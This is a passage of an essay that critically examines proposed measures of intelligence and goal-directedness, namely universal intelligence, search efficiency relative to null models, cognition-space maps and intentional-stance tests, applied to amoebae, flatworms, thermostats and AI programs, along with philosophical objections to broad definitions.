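The agent is π, each environment is μ, and the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. (Search efficiency, discussed below, is also called K but is a different quantity.) An agent's intelligence is the weighted sum of its expected rewards in all these environments, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

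Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earned the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere would score 0.125, while a generalist that earned 0.4 in each would score 0.35. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rate the chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

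To score well, an agent also needs to give up small immediate rewards for larger later ones. In one environment, it earns a little for resting at the bottom of a playground slide, nothing for climbing, and much more for sliding down. An agent that looks only one step ahead will usually stay at the bottom.

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Finding an environment's complexity means proving that no shorter program describes it, but some short programs run for an extremely long time, and no general method can tell which will eventually finish. Legg and Hutter accept this because they wanted a definition, not a practical test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness later worked on a version that researchers could use.

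The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports testing agents in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is especially strong for living things. Preferring simple explanations of a pond may be wise, but that doesn't make a flatworm's success in the pond less important than its success in a simpler environment where flatworms don't live.

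Even an approximate test of universal intelligence would be hard to give to a worm, because experimenters would have to turn thousands of simulated games into signals the worm could sense and rewards it wanted. Universal intelligence, like Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system acquires skills, suits systems that can attempt many kinds of task.

### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin compare systems by measuring how much better each one does at its own problem than blind search would. They build on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who in 1972 described human problem-solving as a search through a space of possible states. Their version of this problem space has five parts, which they specify for an amoeba crawling towards a chemical and for a flatworm regrowing its head.

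| Part | Meaning | Amoeba | Flatworm |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | The situations the system can be in | About 500 patches of the cell's outer layer | The distribution of cell types and voltages |
| Operators | The moves it can make | Pushing out a bulge 3 micrometres long about every 15 seconds | Cell division, cell migration and changes in gene activity |
| Constraints | The moves that are physically impossible | Bulges that would tear the membrane | Moves ruled out by head-to-tail polarity or tissue tension |
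| Evaluation | How good a state is | Energy used per unit of distance | Difference from the normal body shape |
| Horizon | How far ahead the system looks | About 0.3 seconds | About 6 hours |

The horizons are the least convincing entries, because a process can be slow without involving any prediction. The amoeba's horizon is the time the chemical takes to spread across the cell, and the worm's is the length of one stage in the division of its stem cells.

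Search efficiency is then:

K = log₁₀(cost of blind search ÷ cost of the system's own search)

Blind search means choosing moves at random until one reaches the goal. A system that does no better than this has a K of 0. One that is ten times as efficient has a K of 1, and one that is a hundred times as efficient has a K of 2. Efficiency can be measured by energy use, but both worked examples measure it by time.

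The amoeba, *Dictyostelium*, is 100 micrometres from its food, about ten times its own length. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate the blind time by dividing the square of this distance by the rate at which wandering cells spread out, 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. This gives 250 to 333 minutes, or about 17,500 seconds. A cell that follows the chemical takes about 100 seconds, so it is 175 times as fast, and K is about 2.2.

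This is a fairly good comparison because the rate of wandering comes from tracking real cells. The blind cell has the same body and crawls in the same way, so K measures the benefit of following the chemical. But the figures are rough. If the cell advanced 3 micrometres every 15 seconds, as the paper's own description of the bulges suggests, it would need 500 seconds and K would be 1.5. On the other hand, the blind time is too short, which makes K too low. It is the time needed to get 100 micrometres away in any direction, and a wandering cell would usually end up somewhere without food.

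Distance makes a larger difference to K. Blind time grows with the square of the distance, while directed time grows in proportion to the distance. If the food were a millimetre away and the cell could follow the chemical just as well, the blind time would be 100 times as long and the directed time ten times as long. K would rise from 2.2 to 3.2 without the amoeba becoming any more capable, although Chis-Ciure and Levin write that K automatically adjusts for the difficulty of a task.

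About 2,700 transcripts had changed in the flatworms' regrown, barium-tolerant heads, and Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to find the right ten. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700. They assume that each of the worm's roughly 100,000 stem cells tries one new combination every time it divides, which takes 30 hours. Trying every combination would then take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21.

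### What the blind search leaves out

Chis-Ciure and Levin call their estimate for the worm extremely conservative, because the real worm has far more genes to choose from than they count and they assume that all its stem cells search at once. But they also assume that only one combination works, which is the least conservative assumption possible. The next table changes only that assumption. Only the first row is their own result.

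| Combinations that work | Time for a blind search | K |
|---|---|---|
| One in all | 6 × 10²⁷ seconds | 21 |
| One in 10 billion | About 340 years | 3.5 |
| One in 3 million | About 37 days | 0 |
| One in a million | About 12 days | −0.5 |

Nobody knows which row is most accurate, so we can't determine from the experiment whether K is 21 or 0. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* argues that the worms have no time for trial and error and must use some rule of thumb. But under Chis-Ciure and Levin's assumptions, the stem cells could try about 3 million combinations in 37 days, which might or might not be enough.

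The worms may instead have relied on an inherited defence and not searched at all. K would be the same either way because it depends only on how long the worms took.

A high K also doesn't require flexibility. Suppose each of the ten correct changes helped a little on its own. The stem cells could try all 2,700 single changes in one round, keep the best, and repeat. After ten rounds, or about 12 days, they would have all ten, for a K of 21.7. This is higher than the real worm's score, but a process that accepts only improvements can't take a detour. It would get stuck at the first local minimum, as the iron filings do against the card.

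The same method gives an even stranger result for a single molecule. Suppose a protein is a chain of 100 units, each of which can take three positions. The chain has 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. At one shape every 10⁻¹³ seconds, trying them all would take about 5 × 10³⁴ seconds. A protein that folded in one second would have a K of about 35, well above the flatworm's.

The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal used a calculation of this kind in the 1960s to argue that proteins can't fold by random search. They fold quickly because attractions between their parts make many partly folded shapes more stable than unfolded ones, which guides the chain towards its final shape. Very few people would rate a folding protein's intelligence 14 orders of magnitude above that of an animal that rebuilds its head, though someone who thinks intelligence is almost everywhere might grant the protein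 a little.

Chis-Ciure and Levin reply to this kind of example that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the description of blind search. They say the blind searcher must have the same possible moves and the same costs as the real system. One could therefore say that the null model for a protein should include the attractions between its parts. But then the "blind" protein would fold as quickly as the real one, and K would be 0.

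The same reasoning applies to the worm. Its genes regulate one another, so when barium upsets its ions, some combinations of changes are far more likely than others. If the null model included these inherited connections, K would fall, possibly to 0. The proviso doesn't settle whether to include them, because constraints in Chis-Ciure and Levin's sense only rule out impossible moves, and these connections make some possible moves more likely than others. A researcher has to decide whether the connections are part of the worm's physical make-up or part of its search method.

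K therefore measures the benefit of whatever the researcher leaves out of the null model. It is always 0 if the researcher leaves out nothing. With nearly everything left out, K mostly measures how many states there are and how few of them count as success.

K is most informative when the null model lacks one known ability but otherwise matches the real system. The amoeba comparison comes close to this, as does Reid's experiment with slime moulds in a U-shaped trap, where 96% reached the food when they could use their own trails and 33% when they couldn't. If we measure the average number of attempts per success, K is log₁₀(96 ÷ 33), or about 0.46. This is tiny compared with 21, but it clearly measures the benefit of a usable trail.

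Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge the problem with the example of a small brain circuit, for which a random search might run through connection strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of spikes. Each choice would shift K by a constant, and they see it as a virtue of K that researchers have to state their choice. Stating it is an improvement on arguing about words. But the constant would differ between systems, so a different set of reasonable choices could reverse the ranking of two systems.

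### Maps instead of scores

In *Cognition spaces*, Ricard Solé, Levin and colleagues give up the single number. They point out that biologists have never agreed on a definition of life either. Some biologists instead place many living and non-living things on a map with a few axes and ask why some regions are crowded and others empty, and *Cognition spaces* does the same for cognition.

Its map of systems without neurons, which includes a few with neurons for comparison, has axes for spatial complexity, computational complexity and the role of development. A second map, for nervous systems and artificial agents, has axes for computational complexity, agency and the complexity of interactions between agents. Colonies of very simple insects rank high on interaction and low on agency. Honeybee colonies rank higher on agency because individual bees learn more, a difference that a single score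 would not show.

The second map has a large gap because artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency. Solé and colleagues define agency as a system's capacity to keep itself in existence through its own actions. People can copy, pause and restart a program without harming it, so programs are bound to rank low. The gap therefore results partly from this definition. It would be narrower if agency meant only actively pursuing goals, as a model does when it learns to win an unfamiliar game.

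They also propose a formula for agency, 𝒜 = |∂J/∂π|. Here π is the system's way of choosing actions, and J is its expected viability, or distance from breakdown, added up over time. Agency is how much J changes when π changes slightly. The idea is sensible, since an animal's actions affect its survival and a stone's don't.

Taken literally, though, the formula can give a low score to an animal that acts well. Suppose an animal survives best if it spends a quarter of its time feeding. At that point, feeding slightly more or less makes almost no difference to its survival. An animal that fed for this long would therefore have an agency score close to 0, while one that fed too little would score higher. Comparing each animal with one that acted at random would avoid this, but it would bring back the problem of choosing a null model.

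Solé and colleagues' maps place the systems relative to one another, but they state that "the space is not metric", so nobody can say that one system is twice as far along an axis as another. A region may be empty because it is physically impossible, because evolution never reached it, or because engineers haven't built anything there yet. The maps are more useful for suggesting what to build than for measuring systems. Engineers have already put robotic fish into schools of live ones, for example, and these hybrids can show how a few individuals influence a group.

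### Testing whether a system has a goal

Universal intelligence and K both take the goal as given. This is reasonable for an amoeba near food, but a critic may doubt that a regenerating tissue has a goal at all. Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition of purpose left room for interpretation, and later researchers have tried to make it more precise. Many of them start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

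*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this into a calculation. In the paper's simulation, an object moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. If it is a "device", its next move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it. If it is an "agent", it is heading for one of the balloons, perhaps with some mistakes. The two explanations start with even odds, which then shift towards whichever made the observed path more probable.

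When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were more than 900 to one that it was an agent. Another path took 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 would have been enough. The odds still favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to one, because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple reaction rule explained the path well.

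Orseau and colleagues suggest that a thermostat is a borderline case of an agent, because its mechanism ("if the room is too cold, start heating") and its goal ("keep the room close to the set temperature") are about equally simple to describe. A program that plays Go well is easier to describe as an agent, because its goal fits in one sentence, while its mechanism is a huge list of numbers.

The result depends on which goals the researcher allows. An object that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, but the only kind of goal allowed was reaching a balloon. If avoiding walls had also been allowed, the odds would probably have been closer to even.

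In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved that the difficulty is general. Every system behaves ideally for at least one combination of a goal and a set of beliefs. If the system is deterministic, so that the same history always leads to the same action, its behaviour is the only ideal one for some combination. A falling stone, for example, could be assigned the goal of success and the belief that any movement other than falling means permanent failure.

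This is a problem for recognising agents by their behaviour alone. It doesn't invalidate the calculation with balloons, because a goal that just lists everything the stone does predicts nothing beyond what a description of its mechanism would predict. But ruling out such goals requires a preference for simple or useful descriptions, which the proof doesn't provide. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet be used to judge which of the permitted goals and beliefs are better.

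Looking inside a system narrows the choice of beliefs and goals to attribute to it. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether a system's internal states change as beliefs about hidden facts should, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and a goal. A researcher still has to propose the beliefs and the goal first.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or simply not to be hungry. Experiments weaken this objection, since replacing the cheese with bread would rule out some of these goals, but not all of them. Flatworms pose the same problem. A worm that regrows one head may be returning to a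 whole body plan or only to a certain voltage pattern, and an experimenter has to change one without the other to tell which.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) generalises the point. It starts from four conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to what it senses. It argues that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice. The boundary around a person using a stick can include the stick or leave it out. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can count as having that goal, unless the researcher has a principle for excluding it. A fixed rule linking each input to an output can count as adaptive because its outputs vary, or as not adaptive because the rule never changes.

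Abel and colleagues call such a set of choices a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. If they are right, measuring agency could still be worthwhile, since physicists measure speed, which also depends on a frame of reference. But physicists have rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has such rules for agency or for K. Until someone finds them, two laboratories can compare their results only if they used the same frame. They could agree on the boundary, the goal and the null model before an experiment, which would also prevent either of them from choosing a null model afterwards to produce a high score.

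## Whether the notion is too broad to be useful

Even if two laboratories agree on the goal and the null model, a critic could still say that "intelligence" is the wrong word for what they measured. Critics who call the notion too broad may mean that it includes things nobody considers intelligent, that words such as "memory" change their meaning when biologists apply them to cells, that calling these systems intelligent adds nothing to the science, or that no experiment could prove the notion wrong. A good reply to one of these complaints may not answer the others.

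### Marbles, thermostats and rivers

If reaching the same end from many starting points were enough for intelligence, a marble in a bowl, a thermostat and streams would all have some. The marble settles at the bottom wherever in the bowl it is released, and returns there if nudged. The thermostat brings a room back to 20 degrees after a draught. Streams that rise on different mountains reach the same sea.

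Philosophers raised this kind of problem soon after the cyberneticians defined purpose. Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that a still object then "exhibits behavior" whenever things move around it. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their essay. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and mechanical controls steered it instead of a driver. The question is fair for cars, but it doesn't help with marbles, which have neither a driver nor sensors.

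*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reviews the philosopher Ernest Nagel's attempt at a better definition. Nagel characterized goal-directed systems by their plasticity, the ability to reach a goal by different paths and from different starting points, and their persistence, the ability to compensate for disturbances along the way. The marble has both, so Nagel added the condition that the variables governing the system must be independent of one another.

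In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tries five versions of this condition, and none works. If the system needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because gravity acts on it and temperature changes the band's length. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the two forces to work together excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90% water, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other. Requiring the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring ones excludes most genuine cases, because a working system makes one balance the other. Nagel's last version requires this balance to come from how the system is put together. The marble then qualifies again, because it stops returning to the bottom if someone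 smashes the bowl.

Bedau attributes the problem to defining goals without mentioning value. A mammal benefits from having the right amount of water in its blood, but the marble gains nothing by reaching the bottom of the bowl. An AI model also gains nothing by winning a game, so anyone who includes value in the definition may have to say that the model has no goal.

Proponents of diverse intelligence have an easier reply, because they can accept that the marble has a goal in the control sense and deny only that it is intelligent. The test is whether it can still reach its goal when it meets a new obstacle. If someone glues a ridge across the side of the bowl, the marble stops behind it. Bedau's pendulums also fail, since a wall in front of the resting point would stop the bob, with or without a magnet. A thermostat compensates for an open window by running the heating longer, but if someone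 unplugs the heater, it keeps signalling for heat.

The river is a harder case than the iron filings because, unlike them, it can escape from a local minimum. If engineers dam a valley, the water rises until it spills over the lowest point on the rim, perhaps miles from the dam, and it may then reach the sea by a new route. The overflow also cuts a channel that makes the next escape easier.

The Jordan ends in the Dead Sea, more than 400 metres below sea level, and its water never reaches the ocean, so one could object that a river isn't trying to reach the sea. The overflow still counts as a detour if we say that the river's goal is lower ground. Requiring a detour therefore excludes marbles and thermostats but not rivers. The best reason to exclude rivers is that we can already predict the new route from gravity, the shape of the land and the supply of water, and supposing that the river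 is looking for a way out doesn't improve the prediction.

In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) measured degrees of goal-directedness and set no score above which a system counts as goal-directed. Their persistence score is how much more likely than chance a system is to move towards its goal after a disturbance. Their plasticity score depends on how much the system's path lengthens, compared with a straight line, as it starts further from its goal. They applied both scores to bacteria swimming towards a chemical and to a person following heat.

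These scores don't measure intelligence. A dog that walks 30 metres round a fence to reach food 10 metres away would score worse than a marble rolling slowly down through syrup, because the dog spends part of the walk moving away from the food and its path is three times as long as a straight one. (Lee and McShea designed the measures for open spaces, where nobody needs a detour.) In McShea's wider theory, which *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) discusses, a larger "field" guides goal-directed things, as a gradient of food guides a bacterium, and they don't need to have intentions.

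### Does "memory" mean the same thing in a cell?

Fred Adams accepts that plants and cells handle information in impressive ways, but he argues in *Cognition Wars* (2018) that this isn't cognition, which he thinks requires a particular kind of representation. Chis-Ciure and Levin list his three conditions. An internal state must be about something. It must represent that thing under a particular aspect, as Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but not his mother, although they were the same woman. It must also be capable of being wrong.

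Sims, in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, explains that Adams separates sensory information from the concepts that a mind builds out of it. Adams counts behaviour as cognitive only if it involves concepts, and regards the rest as hardwired responses to information. If a person learns by acquiring a belief and a *Stentor* cell learns by becoming less likely to contract, then the word "learning" may have two unrelated meanings.

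Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that flatworms meet the conditions in a basic form. After exposure to octanol, a worm with one head can have a voltage pattern for two, so the pattern is about a body the worm doesn't have. The pattern doesn't contain the forces that build a head. It works only because the cells interpret it, much as readers interpret arbitrary signs. Tissues can also misread a pattern and produce abnormal anatomy.

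A thermostat would pass for the same reason. If its dial is set to 20 degrees in a room at 15, the setting refers to a temperature the room doesn't have. The dial doesn't heat anything, and its position matters only because of how the rest of the device responds to it.

The argument that tissue can misrepresent something rests on confusing instructions with descriptions. If a shopping list says "two loaves" and the shopper comes home with one, the shopper has made a mistake but the list isn't false. The voltage pattern is more like a shopping list than a description. To show misrepresentation, an experimenter would need to find a state that normally tracks the tissue's present condition but is sometimes wrong. The brief depolarisation that produced two-headed worms may have caused such an error by making a rear wound register as a front one. But holding a match under a thermostat also makes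 it register a warm room, so this kind of error wouldn't distinguish tissue from a thermostat.

None of these examples concerns the condition about aspects. To prove that a worm meets it, an experimenter would have to show that the worm pursues an outcome under one description but not another, and it is hard to say what that would mean. The reply therefore doesn't satisfy Adams, unless he also accepts that thermostats have cognition.

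Sims gives a better answer by questioning how much Adams demands. He grants that cognition requires states that are about something, but thinks this comes in degrees. The range runs from states directed at conditions an organism must seek or avoid to stay alive, at the weak end, to concepts a thinker can use when the thing itself is absent. Cognitive scientists study the whole range. Coelho Mollo, in *Intelligent Behaviour*, follows Sims and lists perceptual biases, habits and associative learning among their subjects. If Adams were right, much of human psychology would not be about cognition.

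Adams is right, though, that findings about one end of the range don't automatically apply to the other. *Connecting Unconventional Cognition to Humans* (Colaço, 2023) quotes Lyon's definition of memory as the capacity to retain information "for a length of time greater than zero". The gel that played Pong meets this definition, but we shouldn't expect it to explain how people remember their childhoods.

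The objection matters less for intelligence, because the field's working definition doesn't mention representation, although James himself might have had more sympathy with Adams.

### What work the word does

Someone could accept the broad meaning of "intelligence" and still find it useless. In *Kinds of Intelligence*, Halina treats the word as an umbrella term, useful for directing researchers to a large class of phenomena but too general for detailed work. She rejects the common view that some organisms are flexible thinkers and the rest are rigid machines, because innate tendencies and simple learning also help produce flexible behaviour.

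One of Halina's examples shows why success alone tells us little. From the 1970s, visitors to some American arcades could play noughts and crosses against a chicken, and they hardly ever won. The chicken had learned to peck a switch when a light flashed, and a computer then chose the move. Halina recommends studying specific capacities, such as learning, and looking for the signatures of particular mechanisms instead of counting successes.

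Okasha has a similar doubt about goals. Knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog doesn't help us explain how a salmon finds the stream where it hatched. Psychologists have found that from an early age people tend to see purpose where there is none. Perhaps all the processes we call goal-directed have little in common except that they seem goal-directed to us.

Two philosophers advise against waiting for a precise definition of cognition. Colin Allen argued in 2017 that cognitive scientists don't need one, just as biologists don't need a definition of life. In *Why can't we say what cognition is*, Facchin (2023) argues that nobody can provide one at present, because cognitive science has split into competing traditions. These treat cognition as symbol manipulation, the activity of a self-organising system or a kind of prediction. Each tradition makes progress by its own standards, so there is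 no principled way to choose between their definitions.

Allen thinks that nothing important depends on having a definition of cognition. Facchin's argument leaves room for one later, and he explains that people want one because it could help them decide, for example, whether to spend limited money on bringing microbiologists and psychologists together. On either view, neither the sceptics who exclude bacteria from cognition nor Levin, who includes them, can settle the matter by definition.

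Working without a definition risks what Colaço calls the "Mere Honorific Conclusion", where calling a slime mould cognitive means only that it is worth studying. According to Colaço, sceptics ask Levin why he doesn't call what slime moulds do "schmognition", and Levin answers that separate words would get in the way of a unified account. Colaço thinks the hope of a unified account isn't enough and that the research must also teach us something about human minds. He suggests treating broad definitions as hypotheses and finding out what else the things they cover have in common. The finding that kidney cells responded more strongly to spaced pulses is the kind of result he needs, because it may help explain how people remember.

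Coelho Mollo tries to keep "intelligence" useful by making it narrower than "cognition". On this account, a system is intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. Behaviour is general if it suits many circumstances, flexible if it changes appropriately when circumstances do, and adaptive if it changes appropriately in light of past experience. A program that only recognises objects in pictures is not general enough to qualify.

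Coelho Mollo considers the more liberal view that bacteria and plants have a low degree of intelligence, and finds that this adds little to calling them cognitive. Bacteria and plants could still qualify as intelligent, but only by meeting the same standard as everything else.

This definition makes the word useful because researchers can test each condition separately. *Stentor* cells habituate faster the second time, which is some evidence that they are adaptive. The flatworms that regrew their heads in barium may have been flexible, but we don't know whether they would do better if exposed again. The definition's weak point is the phrase "often enough". Coelho Mollo gives no figure and would set the threshold wherever it is most useful for research, so this definition also depends on usefulness.

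### What could count against it

An observer who is free to choose the goal can make almost anything look successful. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) note that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all maintain a stable pattern. If naming a preferred state were enough to show agency, they argue, the concept could no longer distinguish a cell, which produces its own standards, from a thermostat, which gets them from its user. They also cite DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) on the worry that "agency" is only a label for behaviour that biologists don't yet understand, and that no experiment could refute a claim of agency.

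Levin's answer relies on Dennett's intentional stance. To predict a chess computer's next move, for example, you could trace the currents in its circuits or read its program, but it is usually much easier to assume that it wants to win and look for a good move. Dennett thought that if this assumption predicts the computer's moves well enough, there is no further question about whether it really wants to win.

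Attributing beliefs and desires to something is not always useful. Dennett imagined someone claiming that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that. Levin makes the same point about the thermos flask, and the river is left out for the same reason.

Dennett argued that even someone who could trace every current in the computer would miss a real pattern without the stance. He was answering the objection that such a person wouldn't need the stance, since it only makes up for ignorance. Suppose a woman telephones her broker to buy some shares. A complete physical calculation would predict the call, but it would not by itself reveal that she would have written a letter or gone to the office if the line had been dead. This is James's fixed end with varying means, and it is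 why blocking the usual route is such an informative experiment.

In a 2020 essay, *Cognition all the way down*, Dennett and Levin argued that biologists should treat cells and tissues as agents with agendas, even if unthinking ones. They accepted that this was risky but thought the insights would justify the risk. Chis-Ciure and Levin have since made the position more precise. They say that attributing cognition to a system means claiming that certain tools work on it, and that only experiments can show whether they do. The tools range from cybernetics to psychoanalysis, and different observers may find different ones useful.

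Claims that a system is intelligent can be tested and found wrong. If a tissue can learn, for example, training should change what it does, and the change should depend on the training as learning theory predicts. It would be evidence against the claim if training had no effect, or if a simpler explanation predicted the results better.

Researchers have already reported negative results. Markel found no associative learning in peas, and Kelso and colleagues could not condition flatworms. The barium study by Kapsetaki and colleagues is especially useful because it came from Levin's own laboratory and didn't support the idea that each worm finds its own solution.

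These results count against particular claims, but the general thesis remains too well protected from disproof. Chis-Ciure and Levin write that testing unusual systems is in many ways "an IQ test for the observer". A test designed for rats may indeed not suit a slime mould. But if a positive result is taken to show that the tissue is intelligent, and a negative one that the experimenter wasn't clever enough, no result can count against the thesis. Experimenters could prevent this by stating beforehand which tool should work, what the rival explanation predicts and which result would make them drop the claim.

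Judging the whole programme is harder. Colaço says that if researchers can't establish the connections with human cognition, the programme will degenerate and they should reorient or abandon it, but he sets no deadline. Levin would judge it by the new research it leads to. But a fair comparison would also have to include the discoveries biologists made over the same period without the language of cognition, and the experiments inspired by this language that produced nothing useful.

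A description can also be useful without being literally true. Okasha notes that evolutionary biologists may explain why female rats kill malformed offspring by saying that the mothers know the young won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. This can help a biologist see why the behaviour evolved, but it doesn't show that a rat knows any such thing. Someone who rejects Dennett's view could therefore accept every success of Levin's approach and still regard "intelligent tissue" as convenient shorthand. The claim about which tools work would still be worth testing.

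### The cost of a narrower definition

Critics could avoid many of these difficulties by setting a stricter standard for intelligence. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that only creatures with language can have beliefs and desires, which rules out cells and rivers but also every animal except humans. Few scientists who study animal behaviour accept this.

Okasha describes two less strict tests proposed by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. In the first, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and an experimenter then makes the food unappealing. If the rat presses anyway, it is acting from habit. In the second, the experimenter makes the food depend on a different action, to find out whether the rat notices what now causes the food to appear. Dickinson argues that rats pass both tests. Okasha thinks the second is too strict, because an animal could act on its wants without being able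 to learn such causal relations.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama also consider how an action ends. The agent must register success and move on, persist in a way that is sensitive to the goal, or give up coherently. This sensible addition would help exclude a thermostat that calls for heat from an unplugged heater. But it would also exclude army ants that follow one another in a circle until they die, at least on that occasion.

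A definition of intelligence that requires planning would exclude some impressive hunters. *Portia* spiders make detours to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and they seem to study the ground before they set off. Okasha reports experiments indicating that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view rather than planning the route. The detour still counts as intelligent under the field's working definition, which doesn't require planning.

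Requiring associative learning would also be risky. The flatworms that Kelso and colleagues failed to condition have brains, but a critic who required conditioning could not count them as intelligent until someone succeeded in conditioning them.

Even on the detour test, animals don't reliably do better than other organisms. Most of Reid's slime moulds escaped from a U-shaped trap on clean agar, while a large group of crazy ants stayed stuck in a similar one. A critic who wants to count the ants as intelligent but not the slime mould needs a different test, and a reason for choosing it that doesn't depend on the result.
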